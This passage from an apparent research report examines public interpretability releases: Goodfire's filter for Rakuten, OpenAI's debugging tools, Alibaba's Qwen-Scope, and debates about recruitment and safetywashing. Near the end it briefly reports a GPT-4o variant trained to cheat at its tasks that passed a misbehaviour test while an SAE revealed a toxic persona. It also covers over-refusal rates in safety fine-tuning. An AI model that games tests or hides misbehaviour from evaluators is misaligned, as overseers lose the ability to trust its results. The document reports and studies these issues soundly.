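A filter with 96% precision and 96% recall has an F1 of 96% and misses 40 of every 1,000 personal details. A filter with 93% precision and 99% recall has about the same F1 but misses only 10. Rakuten would presumably prefer the second filter, even though it removes more harmless text.

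Larger models were much better judges but cost far more. Goodfire estimates that GPT-5 Mini cost 10 times as much as the probe for comparable accuracy, and Claude Opus 4.1 cost 500 times as much. In the customer story, the lower figure is 15 times. Prices and models have changed since 2025, so the rough size of these ratios matters more than their exact values. The savings come from using a small model that doesn't have to write an answer, and Goodfire points out that they apply equally to activation probes. They are therefore a good reason to choose a probe over a large judge, but they don't justify using an SAE in the probe.

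### The link to public releases

Goodfire needed an open-weight model because the filter reads activations. But Meta released Llama as a language model, so using it in the filter doesn't count as using a public interpretability tool.

Goodfire had published an SAE for the same Llama model in January 2025 (*Announcing Open-Source SAEs for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 8B*). The team could have built the filter on that SAE, which would have been direct use of a released tool, but Goodfire instead trained a new one on data that included Japanese text.

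Ember, Goodfire's paid platform, had a larger role. According to Goodfire, staff at both companies used it to develop and compare the competing methods. This counts as use in development, the middle of the three strengths of evidence, because a released product helped build a system that serves real users.

It meets that standard only narrowly. Ember's public interface mainly offered ready-made features, which aren't enough to train a new SAE and compare it with other probes. The team probably used parts of the platform that were open only to Goodfire's engineers and close partners.

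There is also little sign that Ember's public launch led Rakuten to work with Goodfire. The two companies became partners in 2024, and Ember opened on 23 December of that year, so they were almost certainly working together already. *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders* describes a desktop demonstration for exploring Llama 3 8B that Goodfire had released earlier. Rakuten may have noticed it, but Goodfire's accounts of the project don't explain how the partnership began.

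Published research contributed more clearly to the filter. The SAE is a variant of BatchTopK, which Bart Bussmann, Patrick Leask and Neel Nanda published in 2024, and the attention probes follow a design from EleutherAI. Goodfire could have used both designs without publicly releasing anything itself.

### Whether the filter is still running

Deng appears to have given the most recent public confirmation in the Latent Space interview of February 2026, saying that the companies had deployed the system a few months earlier and that it was going through all of Rakuten's user queries every day. Goodfire also deprecated Ember's public interface that February, but this need not have affected the filter, because a company can run Llama, an SAE and a random forest on its own machines.

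Rakuten has said less about the project. Its staff helped to write the research post, but when Rakuten (2025) reported on its technology conference that November, it named Anthropic and OpenAI as partners and mentioned neither Goodfire nor the filter. A month earlier, *楽天グループにおけるAI Safety対策について* (Saito and Hirate, 2025), a presentation for a Japanese government panel, described Rakuten's guardrails against malicious prompts, a separate problem from removing customers' details. The company was still tuning those guardrails.

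How many people the filter protects is also unclear. The 44 million people in the title of Goodfire's customer story are those who use any Rakuten service in Japan in a given month. The agents probably had far fewer users when Goodfire published its results, because in November 2025 Rakuten still offered the assistant in its main shopping app only to selected customers.

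## Debugging tools released by OpenAI and Alibaba

Goodfire built Rakuten's filter around a model that Meta had trained. OpenAI and Alibaba train their own models, so they could use interpretability tools to find and fix faults before release. OpenAI has published such tools since 2020, mostly for small or old models. In May 2026 Alibaba, the Chinese company behind the Qwen models, published Qwen-Scope, a set of sparse autoencoders (SAEs), along with experiments that use the SAEs to change how a model is trained.

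### Microscope

In April 2020, OpenAI launched Microscope, a website of pictures showing what each neuron in a set of image-recognition models responds to. The launch post, OpenAI's *Microscope*, gives the number of models as eight in one place and nine in another. Every neuron has its own web address, so if someone claims that a neuron in InceptionV1 detects cars by combining a wheel detector with a window detector, readers can look at all three and judge for themselves.

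The models and the software for making the pictures were already public, but processing whole networks could take hundreds of hours on a graphics processor, and Microscope saved other people that work. OpenAI's researchers also used it to study CLIP, a model that links images with text, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans*. In a statement quoted by Analytics India Magazine, OpenAI said the site's main value lay in "persistent, shared artefacts" for long-term comparison. It is unclear whether OpenAI still maintains the site.

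### GPT-4's explanations of GPT-2's neurons

Labelling hundreds of thousands of neurons by hand would take far too long. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label the neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters.

Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, describe the procedure. The researchers ran GPT-2 on 50,000 texts and showed GPT-4 the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short explanation, such as "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment", an example given in The Decoder's *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*. As in Neuronpedia's guessing game, the model then predicted the activations from the explanation alone. The score is the correlation between the predictions $s_t$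 and the real activations $a_t$:

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2\ \sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations, so it depends on their pattern and not their scale. If the neuron's activations on four tokens are 0, 0, 10 and 0, predictions of 0, 0, 5 and 0 get a perfect score of 1. A stricter test puts the predicted activations into GPT-2 while it runs and measures how much its output changes. Bills and colleagues found that this test took a lot of compute, and they mostly relied on correlation.

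OpenAI published explanations and scores for all 307,200 neurons, along with code and a viewer, and Neuronpedia began with data from this project. OpenAI's announcement reports that over 1,000 explanations scored at least 0.8 but that the vast majority scored poorly. Explanations of neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147. The researchers also searched for directions that were easy to explain, by alternately writing an explanation and adjusting the direction to fit it. Explanations of these directions averaged 0.718. This suggested that directions might be easier to interpret than neurons, although a search that optimises the score is bound to raise it.

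Even a high score was weak evidence that an explanation was accurate. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) checked 300 of the roughly 1,700 explanations that scored at least 0.8. On average, a neuron fired on 64% of the examples its explanation covered, and the explanation covered 50% of the examples on which the neuron fired. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired in a sentence about Wednesday and in one about the Declaration of Independence, but not in one about Thursday.

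The scoring missed such errors because it used only ten texts per neuron, five with strong activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but GPT-4 explains it as "2000 and 2001". If one text in a thousand mentions 2001, the chance that any of the five random texts does is $1 - 0.999^5$, or about 0.5%, so the wrong explanation will nearly always get full marks.

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affected GPT-2's answers. In one kind of test, they had GPT-2 complete "The year after 2023 is" while setting a neuron labelled "years" to the value it takes for a different year. If the neuron carried the year, the answer should have changed to match. The researchers found no evidence that neurons had the effects their labels implied. The labels may still have been partly right, because changing one neuron might not change the answer if a concept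 is spread over many. But someone debugging GPT-2 could not rely on the labels to decide what to change.

### Transformer Debugger, SAEs and weight-sparse models

In March 2024, OpenAI's Superalignment team released Transformer Debugger, a tool that combines automatic explanations with SAEs to investigate specific behaviours of small GPT-2 models. A user asks why the model chose one token over another. The software finds the neurons, attention heads and SAE features that contributed to the choice, displays an explanation of each, and lets the user change these components and see the effect. In its demonstration videos, OpenAI investigates how GPT-2 Small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the model has to choose Mary over John.

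On 6 June 2024, two weeks after Golden Gate Claude, OpenAI's *Extracting concepts from GPT-4* reported 16 million features in GPT-4. OpenAI published a paper, code and a website for viewing features, but the SAEs it offered for download were for GPT-2 Small. Outsiders could look at examples of GPT-4's features but not use them to debug GPT-4.

The November 2025 paper "Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits", covered by mishka_discord (2025), a personal blog, describes a different approach. OpenAI trained models with most of their weights at zero, so each part has few connections and researchers can trace them more easily. This makes a new model easier to interpret, but it doesn't directly help find faults in an existing one.

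### What Qwen-Scope covers

Alibaba's release is closer to current products. *Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes SAEs for every layer of seven open-weight models. Three are Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 8 and 30 billion parameters, and four are Qwen3.5 models, with 2, 9, 27 and 35 billion. Each layer has two SAEs, for a total of 544.

Alibaba's sparse autoencoders (SAEs) cover only the residual stream, and six of the seven models are base models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) offers an alternative for the chat versions of Qwen3. Its training data is public, and it also includes SAEs for the attention and MLP outputs.

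Qwen publishes the weights under its own licence. Deng and colleagues also forbid people to "interfere with model capabilities" for purposes other than scientific research. Read literally, this restriction could rule out some of the product uses the paper demonstrates.

The paper's two steering examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often steering works. In one, a Qwen3 model answered an English prompt partly in Chinese. The team ranked the active features, found one for Chinese and suppressed it, and the model then answered entirely in English. In the other, a feature for classical Chinese changed the style of a story.

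### Using features to choose tests and training data

Developers run each new version of a model through many benchmarks, and some of this testing is redundant. Deng and colleagues record which features are active at the end of each question. If further questions soon stop adding new features, the benchmark is repetitive. For a benchmark with $N$ questions that activates $|F|$ different features, let $c_n$ be the average share of those features that $n$ random questions activate. The redundancy is then

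$$\hat{R} = \frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c_n$$

Three questions that all activate the same two features have a redundancy of $(1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 1.5$. If each question activates two features of its own, the redundancy is $(\tfrac{1}{3} + \tfrac{2}{3} + 1)/6 \approx 0.33$.

The team compared this with a direct measure, based on how few questions were needed to rank 26 model checkpoints in the same order as the full benchmark. Across 17 benchmarks, the two measures had a rank correlation of about 0.85. This is a promising way to save computing, but the advice about specific benchmarks is less well supported. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features activated by GSM8K, a set of school problems. Deng and colleagues conclude that a developer who uses MATH can safely drop GSM8K, but that would leave 37% of GSM8K's features untested.

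To detect toxic text, the team chose features that fired more often on toxic examples than on clean ones, and flagged any text that activated one of them. On English, the best layers had an F1 above 0.90. Across 13 languages, using a tenth of the labelled examples preserved about 99% of the performance. Features found in English worked well on Russian and French but much less well on Amharic. The team did not compare its method with a linear probe or a fine-tuned classifier, methods that had matched or beaten SAEs in several earlier tests.

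SAE features can also help researchers identify what a training set lacks. Deng and colleagues looked for safety-related features that were inactive on every example in a sample of training data. They had GPT-4 write prompts based on the features' descriptions, then kept the prompts that activated the intended features. They then fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on different mixtures of examples.

| Safety examples used | Harmful requests that succeeded | Harmless requests refused | Overall accuracy |
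|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 real | 22.0% | 34.5% | 71.75% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 untargeted synthetic | 20.0% | 36.0% | 72.00% |
| 4,000 real and 4,000 feature-targeted synthetic | 24.0% | 20.5% | 77.75% |
| 120,000 real | 21.0% | 21.5% | 78.75% |

The targeted mixture came close to the overall accuracy achieved with 120,000 real examples. It beat the other two small mixtures only because it refused fewer harmless requests, and it let slightly more harmful requests through than either of them. The result would therefore appeal more to a developer worried about excessive refusals than to one worried about jailbreaks.

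### Training against rare faults

Multilingual models occasionally slip into the wrong language. Deng and colleagues found that a feature for Chinese grew stronger over the tokens before a slip into Chinese. They therefore added a penalty during fine-tuning:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_s \max(0,\ f_s(\mathbf{x}) - \alpha)\right]$$

$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE}}$ is the ordinary training loss, $f_s(\mathbf{x})$ is the value of a Chinese feature before the sparsity rule is applied, and $\alpha$ is that feature's usual value in the language of the text. If the usual value in French is −1, a value of 2 counts as an excess of 3, while −2 adds no penalty.

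With the larger of two training sets, the penalty reduced the 1.7-billion-parameter model's slips into Chinese from 0.81% of responses to 0.22%. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the rate fell only from 0.96% to 0.66%, and two of the baseline methods reached 0.70%, so SAE features added little. With the smaller training set, the 8-billion-parameter model scored about 2 points lower on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, than it did after ordinary fine-tuning.

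Another rare fault is endless repetition. Penalizing repetition features could do harm, because the same features are active when a model properly repeats a question or lists answer choices. The team used reinforcement learning instead. It first tried steering the model towards good answers that the model could learn from, but steering alone could not produce correct reasoning and risked making the text less fluent.

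The team then did the opposite, steering one answer in each group into repeating itself. The training method compares answers within a group, so it can't correct a fault that none of them contains. Supplying a bad example solves this, and clumsy writing in that example hardly matters because the model is supposed to avoid it. In all three models tested, repetition fell much further than with ordinary reinforcement learning. But Deng and colleagues did not test a simpler source of bad examples, such as copying the same sentence over and over, so it is unclear how much the SAE contributed.

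### Whether Alibaba used the methods in a released model

The experiments show what SAEs can do in training, but not that Alibaba used them to produce a released Qwen model. The safety experiment fine-tuned a finished model on existing datasets and synthetic text, and the work on language slips and repetition produced experimental versions for comparison. Deng and colleagues present these as practical development workflows but do not name a released model produced with one.

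Use inside the company is still plausible, since the team belongs to Qwen and trained the SAEs on private pretraining data.

### What happened after the teams moved on

OpenAI stopped updating Transformer Debugger twelve weeks after the project appeared on GitHub, with the last code change on 4 June 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms. By spring 2025 the project had over 4,000 stars and nine open issues, and SourcePulse's *transformer-debugger* later listed it as inactive. SourcePulse's *automated-interpretability* showed that the code for the neuron explanations had also gone about a year without a change at the time.

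Staff departures are probably part of the explanation. Willison points out in *Extracting Concepts from GPT-4*, a note on the June 2024 SAE release, that two of the paper's nine authors, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, had left OpenAI within the previous month. Leike had also worked on Transformer Debugger, as had Nick Cammarata, who later joined Goodfire. By December, Atkinson and Feucht were calling OpenAI's interpretability team "departed but not forgotten".

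But OpenAI kept working on interpretability. Dan Mossing, the first-named author of Transformer Debugger, was leading its interpretability team when the weight-sparse models came out in 2025. OpenAI therefore still had someone who knew the old tool well, so a change of research direction probably mattered at least as much as the departures.

The neuron-explanation method lasted longer because other people adopted it. PyPI's *automated-interpretability* is an updated package with Neuronpedia's changes and a notice that it is not officially affiliated with OpenAI. The method is still used for SAE features, according to Neuronpedia's *oai_token-act-pair*. EleutherAI developed an open-source alternative and estimated that labelling 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with an open model, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods. Users can still browse OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 Small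 on Neuronpedia's *Sparse Autoencoder for GPT2-Small* (2024).

Transformer Debugger is harder for others to adopt because it needs its own server and web application, supports only GPT-2 models, and gets some of its data from OpenAI's online storage. Researchers can instead use Anthropic's circuit-tracer to study why a newer model produced a particular token.

Qwen-Scope is too recent for a fair comparison of upkeep. Its weight files should need less maintenance than an application, but they work only with the models Alibaba trained them for. Neuronpedia's *Qwen Scope* lets visitors browse features of the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, although the site had not enabled live tests on new text. The May 2026 suite does not cover the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Hugging Face's *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)*, made by an outside developer, provides an SAE for each of that model's 64 layers, each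 trained on 110 million tokens of coding text.

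## How the value divides between research, recruitment, reputation and revenue

OpenAI stopped updating Transformer Debugger after twelve weeks, while Neuronpedia has kept growing for three years. Part of the difference may come from what each organisation wanted from its release, but this is hard to check because organisations seldom publish what a release cost them or what they gained. The table below describes the situation in late 2026. It leaves out Rakuten's filter, which outsiders could never use. "Unknown" marks points with no known published figure or account.

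| Release | Cost to the releaser | Price to users | What people can download | Still available? | Outside research | Hiring | Press or fundraising |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Claude | Unknown | Free | Nothing | No, closed after 24 hours | Imitations on open models | Unknown | New York Times article about the research |
| Gemma Scope and Gemma Scope 2 | Unknown in money; the first took over 20% of GPT-3's training compute | Free | Weights and a tutorial | Yes | Many papers | Used in a training course; hires unknown | Trade press |
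| Neuronpedia | Unknown in total; Lin once asked for $250,000 for a year | Free | Code and data | Yes | Labels and graphs for several studies | Unknown | Charitable grants |
| Anthropic's open tools | Unknown | Free | Code and some trained components | Yes | Replications and improved versions | Several came from a fellowship that feeds Anthropic's hiring | Press coverage of the Jacobian Lens |
| Ember | Unknown | Paid; rates unknown | Nothing from the service itself | No | Little known | Job advertisement in a product post | Named in a $50 million funding announcement |
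| Goodfire's Llama SAEs | Unknown | Free | Weights, minus features judged harmful | Yes | Some demand through Neuronpedia | Unknown | Unknown |
| Silico | Unknown | $1,000 per seat a month for enterprises | Nothing | Yes, on request | None known | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI's tools, 2020–2024 | Unknown | Free | Code, neuron explanations, GPT-2 SAEs | Partly | Critical tests and successor tools | Unknown | Trade press |
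| Qwen-Scope | Unknown | Free, with restrictions on use | Weights | Yes | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### What each purpose would lead one to expect

An organisation that wants to provide research infrastructure should publish weights, explain how to use them, and fix what breaks. One that wants publicity needs a short, striking demonstration that people can enjoy without training. One that wants to recruit should get the tool into courses and place it next to job notices. A company with a product should charge for it and restrict access to it.

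These expectations overlap, since free weights also impress researchers, and courses tend to teach good tools. The best evidence of why a lab released a tool is expensive work that serves only one purpose. Newspapers are unlikely to write about an SAE for a single layer of a small model, so publicity is a poor explanation for why Google DeepMind trained SAEs for every layer.

Golden Gate Claude fits the publicity pattern almost exactly. It was available for a day, anyone could enjoy it, and it gave researchers nothing they could run themselves.

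Gemma Scope looks much more like infrastructure. When Google DeepMind announced the second suite, it suggested using transcoders with about 16,000 features instead of 262,000 for attribution graphs, because the graphs can take a great deal of computation on the larger models. A team that only wanted attention wouldn't bother to give such advice. The company evidently cared about its reputation too, since it advertised the suite's record size, but it could only earn a reputation for making good research tools if researchers found them useful.

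OpenAI's Transformer Debugger and Anthropic's HeadVis don't fit any of the four patterns well. Both have public code that has had little or no maintenance. Neither is a product, and a debugger for GPT-2 makes poor publicity. The simplest explanation is that the teams had already built the tools for their own work and could publish them with little extra work. Releases of this kind may be common, and they are weak evidence of a strategy.

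Goodfire restricted access to Ember, as one would expect of a product, but soon gave away the underlying SAEs. It would have kept them private if it had thought customers were paying mainly for them, so it presumably expected people to pay for the hosting, the labels and Auto Steer. It presumably also hoped that the free weights would earn it goodwill among researchers. Silico is a more conventional product. Goodfire is the only organisation in the table that charged for its tools, and its revenue from them is unknown. Google and Alibaba may gain customers when researchers get used to Gemma and Qwen, but nobody has measured this.

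### ARENA and MATS

Many newcomers learn about Google DeepMind's SAEs through ARENA, a five-week course in London that trains people for technical work in AI safety. Google DeepMind said in its December 2025 announcement that ARENA would update its teaching material from the first Gemma Scope to the second. ARENA's founder, Callum McDougall, works at Google DeepMind, and people from the company gave two of the three guest talks in the interpretability week of the summer 2026 course.

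That week covered SAEs, probes and attribution graphs, among other methods. Nine of the 26 participants chose interpretability as their favourite part of the curriculum, more than chose any other topic. Their average rating of their own skill in it rose from 3.7 to about 6.3 out of 10.

Google DeepMind therefore gets a supply of people who know its tools, and charities pay for much of the teaching. Open Philanthropy's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator* (2025) describes one grant of £817,200. But not all of these people go to Google. In its advertisement for the previous course, ARENA said that alumni had become engineers at Apollo Research, the evaluation group METR and the UK's AI Security Institute, and that some had started their own organisations.

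When the 2026 course ended, six of the 26 participants had confirmed full-time jobs in AI safety, but all six had their offers before it began, so the 23% is not a placement rate. Another six were still in hiring processes, and ARENA credits two of these processes directly to the participants' time at the course and its shared offices. Those two cases are weak evidence of Gemma Scope's effect on recruitment, since the course also covered reinforcement learning and model evaluation, and participants met possible employers over lunch.

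MATS, the training programme that helped to produce Anthropic's Assistant Axis, has a more direct link to Google DeepMind through Neel Nanda, who leads the team behind Gemma Scope and is a MATS mentor. In his 2025 call for applicants, *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open (Due Aug 29)*, Nanda reported that he had mentored 50 junior researchers in three years. Seven former scholars were doing interpretability research at leading AI companies, including Arthur Conmy, who worked under Nanda at Google DeepMind.

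This is good evidence that mentoring and hiring go together, but much weaker evidence about the tools' role in hiring. Nanda mentions Conmy as an example of a scholar who arrived with several strong interpretability papers, so Conmy might well have found such a job anyway. Nanda also does not use the programme to promote SAEs. The call for applicants describes them as useful but "easy to waste effort using" when a simpler method would do.

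MATS surveyed its alumni in 2025 about how the programme had helped them, and 123 responded. Of these, 32 credited better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger résumé, 24 professional connections and 21 a mentor's reference. The published list includes no particular tool, although practice with Gemma Scope could have contributed to someone's skills. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to respond, and that their own view of what helped them is not a controlled estimate.

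### The Anthropic Fellows programme

Anthropic's fellowship is the clearest link between public tools and hiring, though the recruitment programme came first and produced the tools. The fellowship started in December 2024 with places for 10 to 15 people, according to Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week*. More than 200 have taken part since early 2025. Anthropic lists circuit-tracer among the fellows' published work. According to an Anthropic job notice, fellows Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski developed it, with two Anthropic researchers as mentors.

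Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts later joined Anthropic full-time. Anthropic also states, in a notice for a related fellowship, that 25% to 50% of fellows in previous cohorts received a full-time offer, though it doesn't guarantee one. The first figure counts hires and the second counts offers, which some people decline, but both suggest that the fellowship works partly as a long job interview. Anthropic says it wants applicants who would be interested in a full-time role.

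The programme's design also helps explain why Anthropic's open tools run on models such as Gemma or Llama and not on Claude. According to an Anthropic notice for graduate students, fellows mainly use open-source models and public interfaces and aim to produce something public, so their interpretability projects naturally result in public code for open models. Outsiders can use these tools, and Anthropic has four months to see how each fellow works.

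The hiring figures cover the whole programme, which includes security and the welfare of AI models as well as interpretability, so they don't show how many interpretability fellows Anthropic hired. They also don't show anything about people who applied to the company because they had enjoyed using circuit-tracer.

The evidence for recruitment value is even weaker for Goodfire. Its November 2024 post on the advantages of feature steering ended with a hiring notice for readers who were "obsessed with interpretability". Such a notice takes almost no effort to add, and there is no public record of who responded to it.

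### Why a hire after a release proves little

Suppose a laboratory hires 8 interpretability researchers in the year before it releases a tool and 12 in the year after, while a similar laboratory with no release goes from 8 hires to 11 over the same period. The first laboratory would probably have hired about three more people anyway, so only about one of its four additional hires might be due to the release. With numbers this small, that difference could easily be chance.

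The field was growing that fast. In a 2025 interview with Nanda, the podcast host Robert Wiblin described it as "exploding from a handful of researchers five years ago to hundreds today". Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) was already advertising open positions on the company's interpretability team in April, a month before Golden Gate Claude. Funding also makes it harder to isolate the effect of releases on recruitment. After its $50 million funding round, Goodfire would probably have hired people whether or not they liked its software.

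Training programmes also contribute to the creation of tools. MATS counts the founding of Decode Research, the nonprofit behind Neuronpedia, among the results of its summer 2024 cohort, because one of the scholars was a co-founder. An archived MATS page lists Joseph Bloom, who had helped turn Neuronpedia into a service for SAE research, under the UK AI Security Institute. His experience of building a public tool may have helped this government body to recruit him, and the tool's own organisation lost a developer.

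Better evidence would not be hard to collect. A laboratory could ask every applicant, before any interview, what made them apply and which of its tools they had used, and then publish the totals. None of the organisations in the table is known to have done this.

### What reporters and investors made of the tools

Golden Gate Claude and the paper behind it drew a lot of attention. *The New York Times* covered the research on the day the paper came out, and the essay *I Am the Golden Gate Bridge* discussed it at length for readers interested in AI safety.

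Even inaccurate coverage can improve a company's reputation. InfoQ's *Google Releases Gemma Scope 2 to Deepen Understanding of LLM Behavior*, written for software developers, opens by stating that the suite interprets "Gemini 3 models". Gemma Scope 2 works only on the open Gemma 3 models, whereas Gemini models are proprietary and outsiders cannot inspect them. The error was probably a slip, since the article names the right models further down and Google's own announcement was clear. But someone who read only the first sentence would think that Google had opened its main commercial product to inspection.

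Investors' praise also needs some caution. Dario Amodei, who endorsed interpretability in Goodfire's April 2025 announcement, headed a company that was investing in the round. Goodfire planned to spend some of the money on Ember, which suggests that the product helped raise it. Goodfire also drew attention to its researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who had written well-known papers and must have helped as well.

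By the third funding round, coverage no longer mentioned the public service. SiliconANGLE's *Goodfire raises $150M in funding to enhance its AI interpretability platform* (2026) describes Goodfire's newer platform and its projects with partners, but leaves out Ember and the open SAEs. It also reports that Goodfire would spend some of the money on "AI interoperability research", apparently a mistake for "interpretability".

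### Whether this work flatters its makers

The charge that interpretability makes AI companies look safer than they are is older than most of these releases. In *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* (August 2023), Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that some safety research exists to make the large laboratories' work on more powerful models seem legitimate. Segerie also thought that the field overpraised its own results. Researchers had recently found a way to break the safeguards of leading models without studying their internals, and Segerie suggested that people would have been much more excited if the same result had come from interpretability.

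Stephen Casper's *EIS XIII: Reflections on Anthropic's SAE Research Circa May 2024* (2024) came out on the same day as the paper behind Golden Gate Claude. Casper called the experiments brilliant but complained that Anthropic kept showing hand-picked examples and never tested whether SAEs were better than existing methods at a practical task. Casper was beginning to suspect that "safety washing" explained Anthropic's research better than practical safety work did.

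Casper had published ten predictions about the paper beforehand, and scored it by adding $1 - p$ for each prediction that came true and subtracting $p$ for each that did not, where $p$ was the probability Casper had given. Three came true, and the total was −0.74:

$$\sum_{\text{true}} (1 - p_i) - \sum_{\text{false}} p_i = 3 - \sum_{i=1}^{10} p_i = -0.74$$

The probabilities must therefore have added up to 3.74, so Casper had expected between three and four successes. There were three, which is slightly disappointing but weak evidence for a serious accusation. It is more important that one of the failed predictions was that Anthropic would find and remove a harmful behaviour at least as well as other methods could.

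Casper also worried about the effect on policy. The investment firm a16z had claimed in a policy document that recent advances had "resolved" the problem of AI models being black boxes. Several readers replied that this was a16z's fault, since Anthropic's researchers had always said that much remained to be done. Casper largely accepted this, but thought that sweeping statements about SAEs had contributed to the misconception, and that researchers could reasonably write in a way that is harder to misuse. Another reader defended eye-catching results as a way to build interest in the field. Another defence was that independent researchers could run the missing comparisons themselves, whereas only a company like Anthropic could test SAEs on a model of that size. But outsiders could not run those comparisons on Claude, because Anthropic had kept both the model and the SAEs private.

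The term safetywashing got a more exact meaning two months later. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, use it for cases where people present work as safety research although it does not improve safety more than it improves a model's other properties. They looked for a measurable version of this in safety benchmarks. First they put the scores of dozens of models on ordinary ability tests into a table $B$, with each test rescaled to the same mean and variance. They then found the single direction $PC_1$ along which the models differed most, and gave each model $i$ a capabilities score:

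$$\text{capabilities score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

Finally, they ranked the models by this score and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. For example, if five models have the same order on both lists except that the top two swap places, the rank correlation is $1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{5 \times 24} = 0.9$, so the safety benchmark adds little information beyond the capability tests.

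About half of the safety benchmarks that Ren and colleagues studied closely tracked general ability. The correlation was 81% for TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and 82% for ETHICS, a test of moral knowledge. A company can raise its scores on these by training a bigger model, then report the gain as progress on safety. Ren and colleagues say companies do this partly for public relations and partly because people tend to accept anything from a well-known safety team as safety research. The second reason seems a fair worry about interpretability.

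But the study contains no evidence on interpretability itself. Ren and colleagues left out research on model transparency because it had no well-established benchmarks. Their typical case of safetywashing doesn't fit these releases either, since publishing an SAE for Gemma doesn't make any model more capable. Casper's objection is closer to the general definition, under which a tool that fails to improve safety could count as safetywashing if its makers promote it as safety work.

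Later evidence partly supports Casper, whose doubts about how much SAEs had been shown to do were well founded. When researchers made the comparisons that Casper had asked for, SAEs mostly did worse than other methods at steering models and at detecting harmful requests. *Critiques of Interpretability*, a section of the textbook by the French AI safety centre CeSIA, still puts limited practical use at the top of its list of weaknesses.

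The accusation about motives has held up less well. One of Casper's readers had said that Casper's view would look more convincing if Anthropic made no real progress within a year on checking how robust its approach was. Five months later, Anthropic published a study of social biases that made feature steering look unreliable, and Google DeepMind staff later reported discouraging results with SAEs. Companies that wanted only good publicity would have had little reason to publish any of this. A company's statements about safety are also easier to trust when it gives critics the tools to test them, as Google DeepMind did with Gemma Scope but Anthropic did not with Golden Gate Claude.

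Anthropic's more recent work is also closer to what Casper wanted. In the 2026 auditing game, Anthropic compared auditors with and without a natural language autoencoder on the same task. If the auditor is equally capable in both conditions, this comparison avoids the problem that Ren and colleagues found, because better results can't be due to a more capable auditor.

### Whether interpretability attracts too many people

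Segerie also complained that interpretability works as a "honeypot" for junior researchers, who enjoy it so much that they neglect more useful work. In June 2023, 14 of the 16 final projects at ARENA were about interpretability. Apart Research's interpretability hackathons drew about three times as many participants as its other hackathons. Segerie used interpretability in teaching and thought it an excellent way to get technical people interested in AI safety, but wanted most of them to move on to something else.

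The person who had run that ARENA course objected to this use of the figures, saying that the final projects were mainly meant as engineering practice and that many participants had chosen interpretability because they spent so much time around interpretability researchers. The organiser had since joined Nanda's group at MATS, an example of the attraction Segerie described. Another commenter thought that interpretability was almost the only area in which junior researchers could do productive work. The AI researcher Richard Ngo, who strongly disagreed with most of the essay, conceded that junior researchers were probably giving interpretability too much weight. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, speaking personally, called the company's interpretability work a bet on creating new abilities that later safety methods could build on.

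Public releases can't be the main cause of the pattern Segerie saw, because nearly all the tools in the table came later, but they could have made it worse. Free SAEs and a website that needs no setup make interpretability research easy to start alone with a laptop and a few weekends, while a study of how people should supervise powerful AI agents is harder to start that way.

The training programmes have since given interpretability a smaller role. At MATS, 52% of presentations in the winter 2023–24 cohort featured interpretability, according to its own retrospective. A year later, MATS deliberately reduced that share in favour of evaluations and of research on overseeing and controlling AI systems. ARENA has added material on controlling AI systems, and one participant in a 2026 course asked whether it should spend less time on interpretability because the industry's priorities had shifted.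 Applications to ARENA still rose from about 370 to 571 between its two courses that year, so the change does not seem to have put applicants off.

Researchers can also leave safety work altogether. In a 2024 analysis of its alumni, MATS listed three who had gone on to work on AI capabilities, including one on Anthropic's pretraining team. That is a small number for a programme of this size, and the list doesn't show whether any of the three had worked on interpretability.

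Segerie later reviewed the 2023 essay and was still glad to have written it, but thought some of its claims were now wrong. SAEs were one of the main reasons Segerie had become more hopeful about interpretability. In 2025, another reader pointed to a study of a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to cheat at its tasks. The model scored 0% on the main test for misbehaviour, yet an SAE showed that a feature for a toxic persona had become more active. OpenAI used its own SAE on its own model, so the study supports interpretability research but doesn't show that anyone needed a public release.

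*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a reply to Google DeepMind's essay on pragmatic interpretability, argues that if researchers have to beat simpler methods at every step, only work that does so will survive, whether or not it helps anyone understand a model. On that view, a free SAE is worth having even if it performs worse than a probe, because it lets people pursue questions that no benchmark rewards.

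## Whether public releases have changed how deployed models are built and monitored

Rakuten's filter for personal information is the best-documented case of a released interpretability product being used to build a live system, and even that filter had only a narrow link to Ember. Google also uses interpretability probes to monitor Gemini, and Anthropic examines the activations of new Claude models before releasing them. The origins of these methods show whether a public tool contributed to them.

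### Google's probes for Gemini

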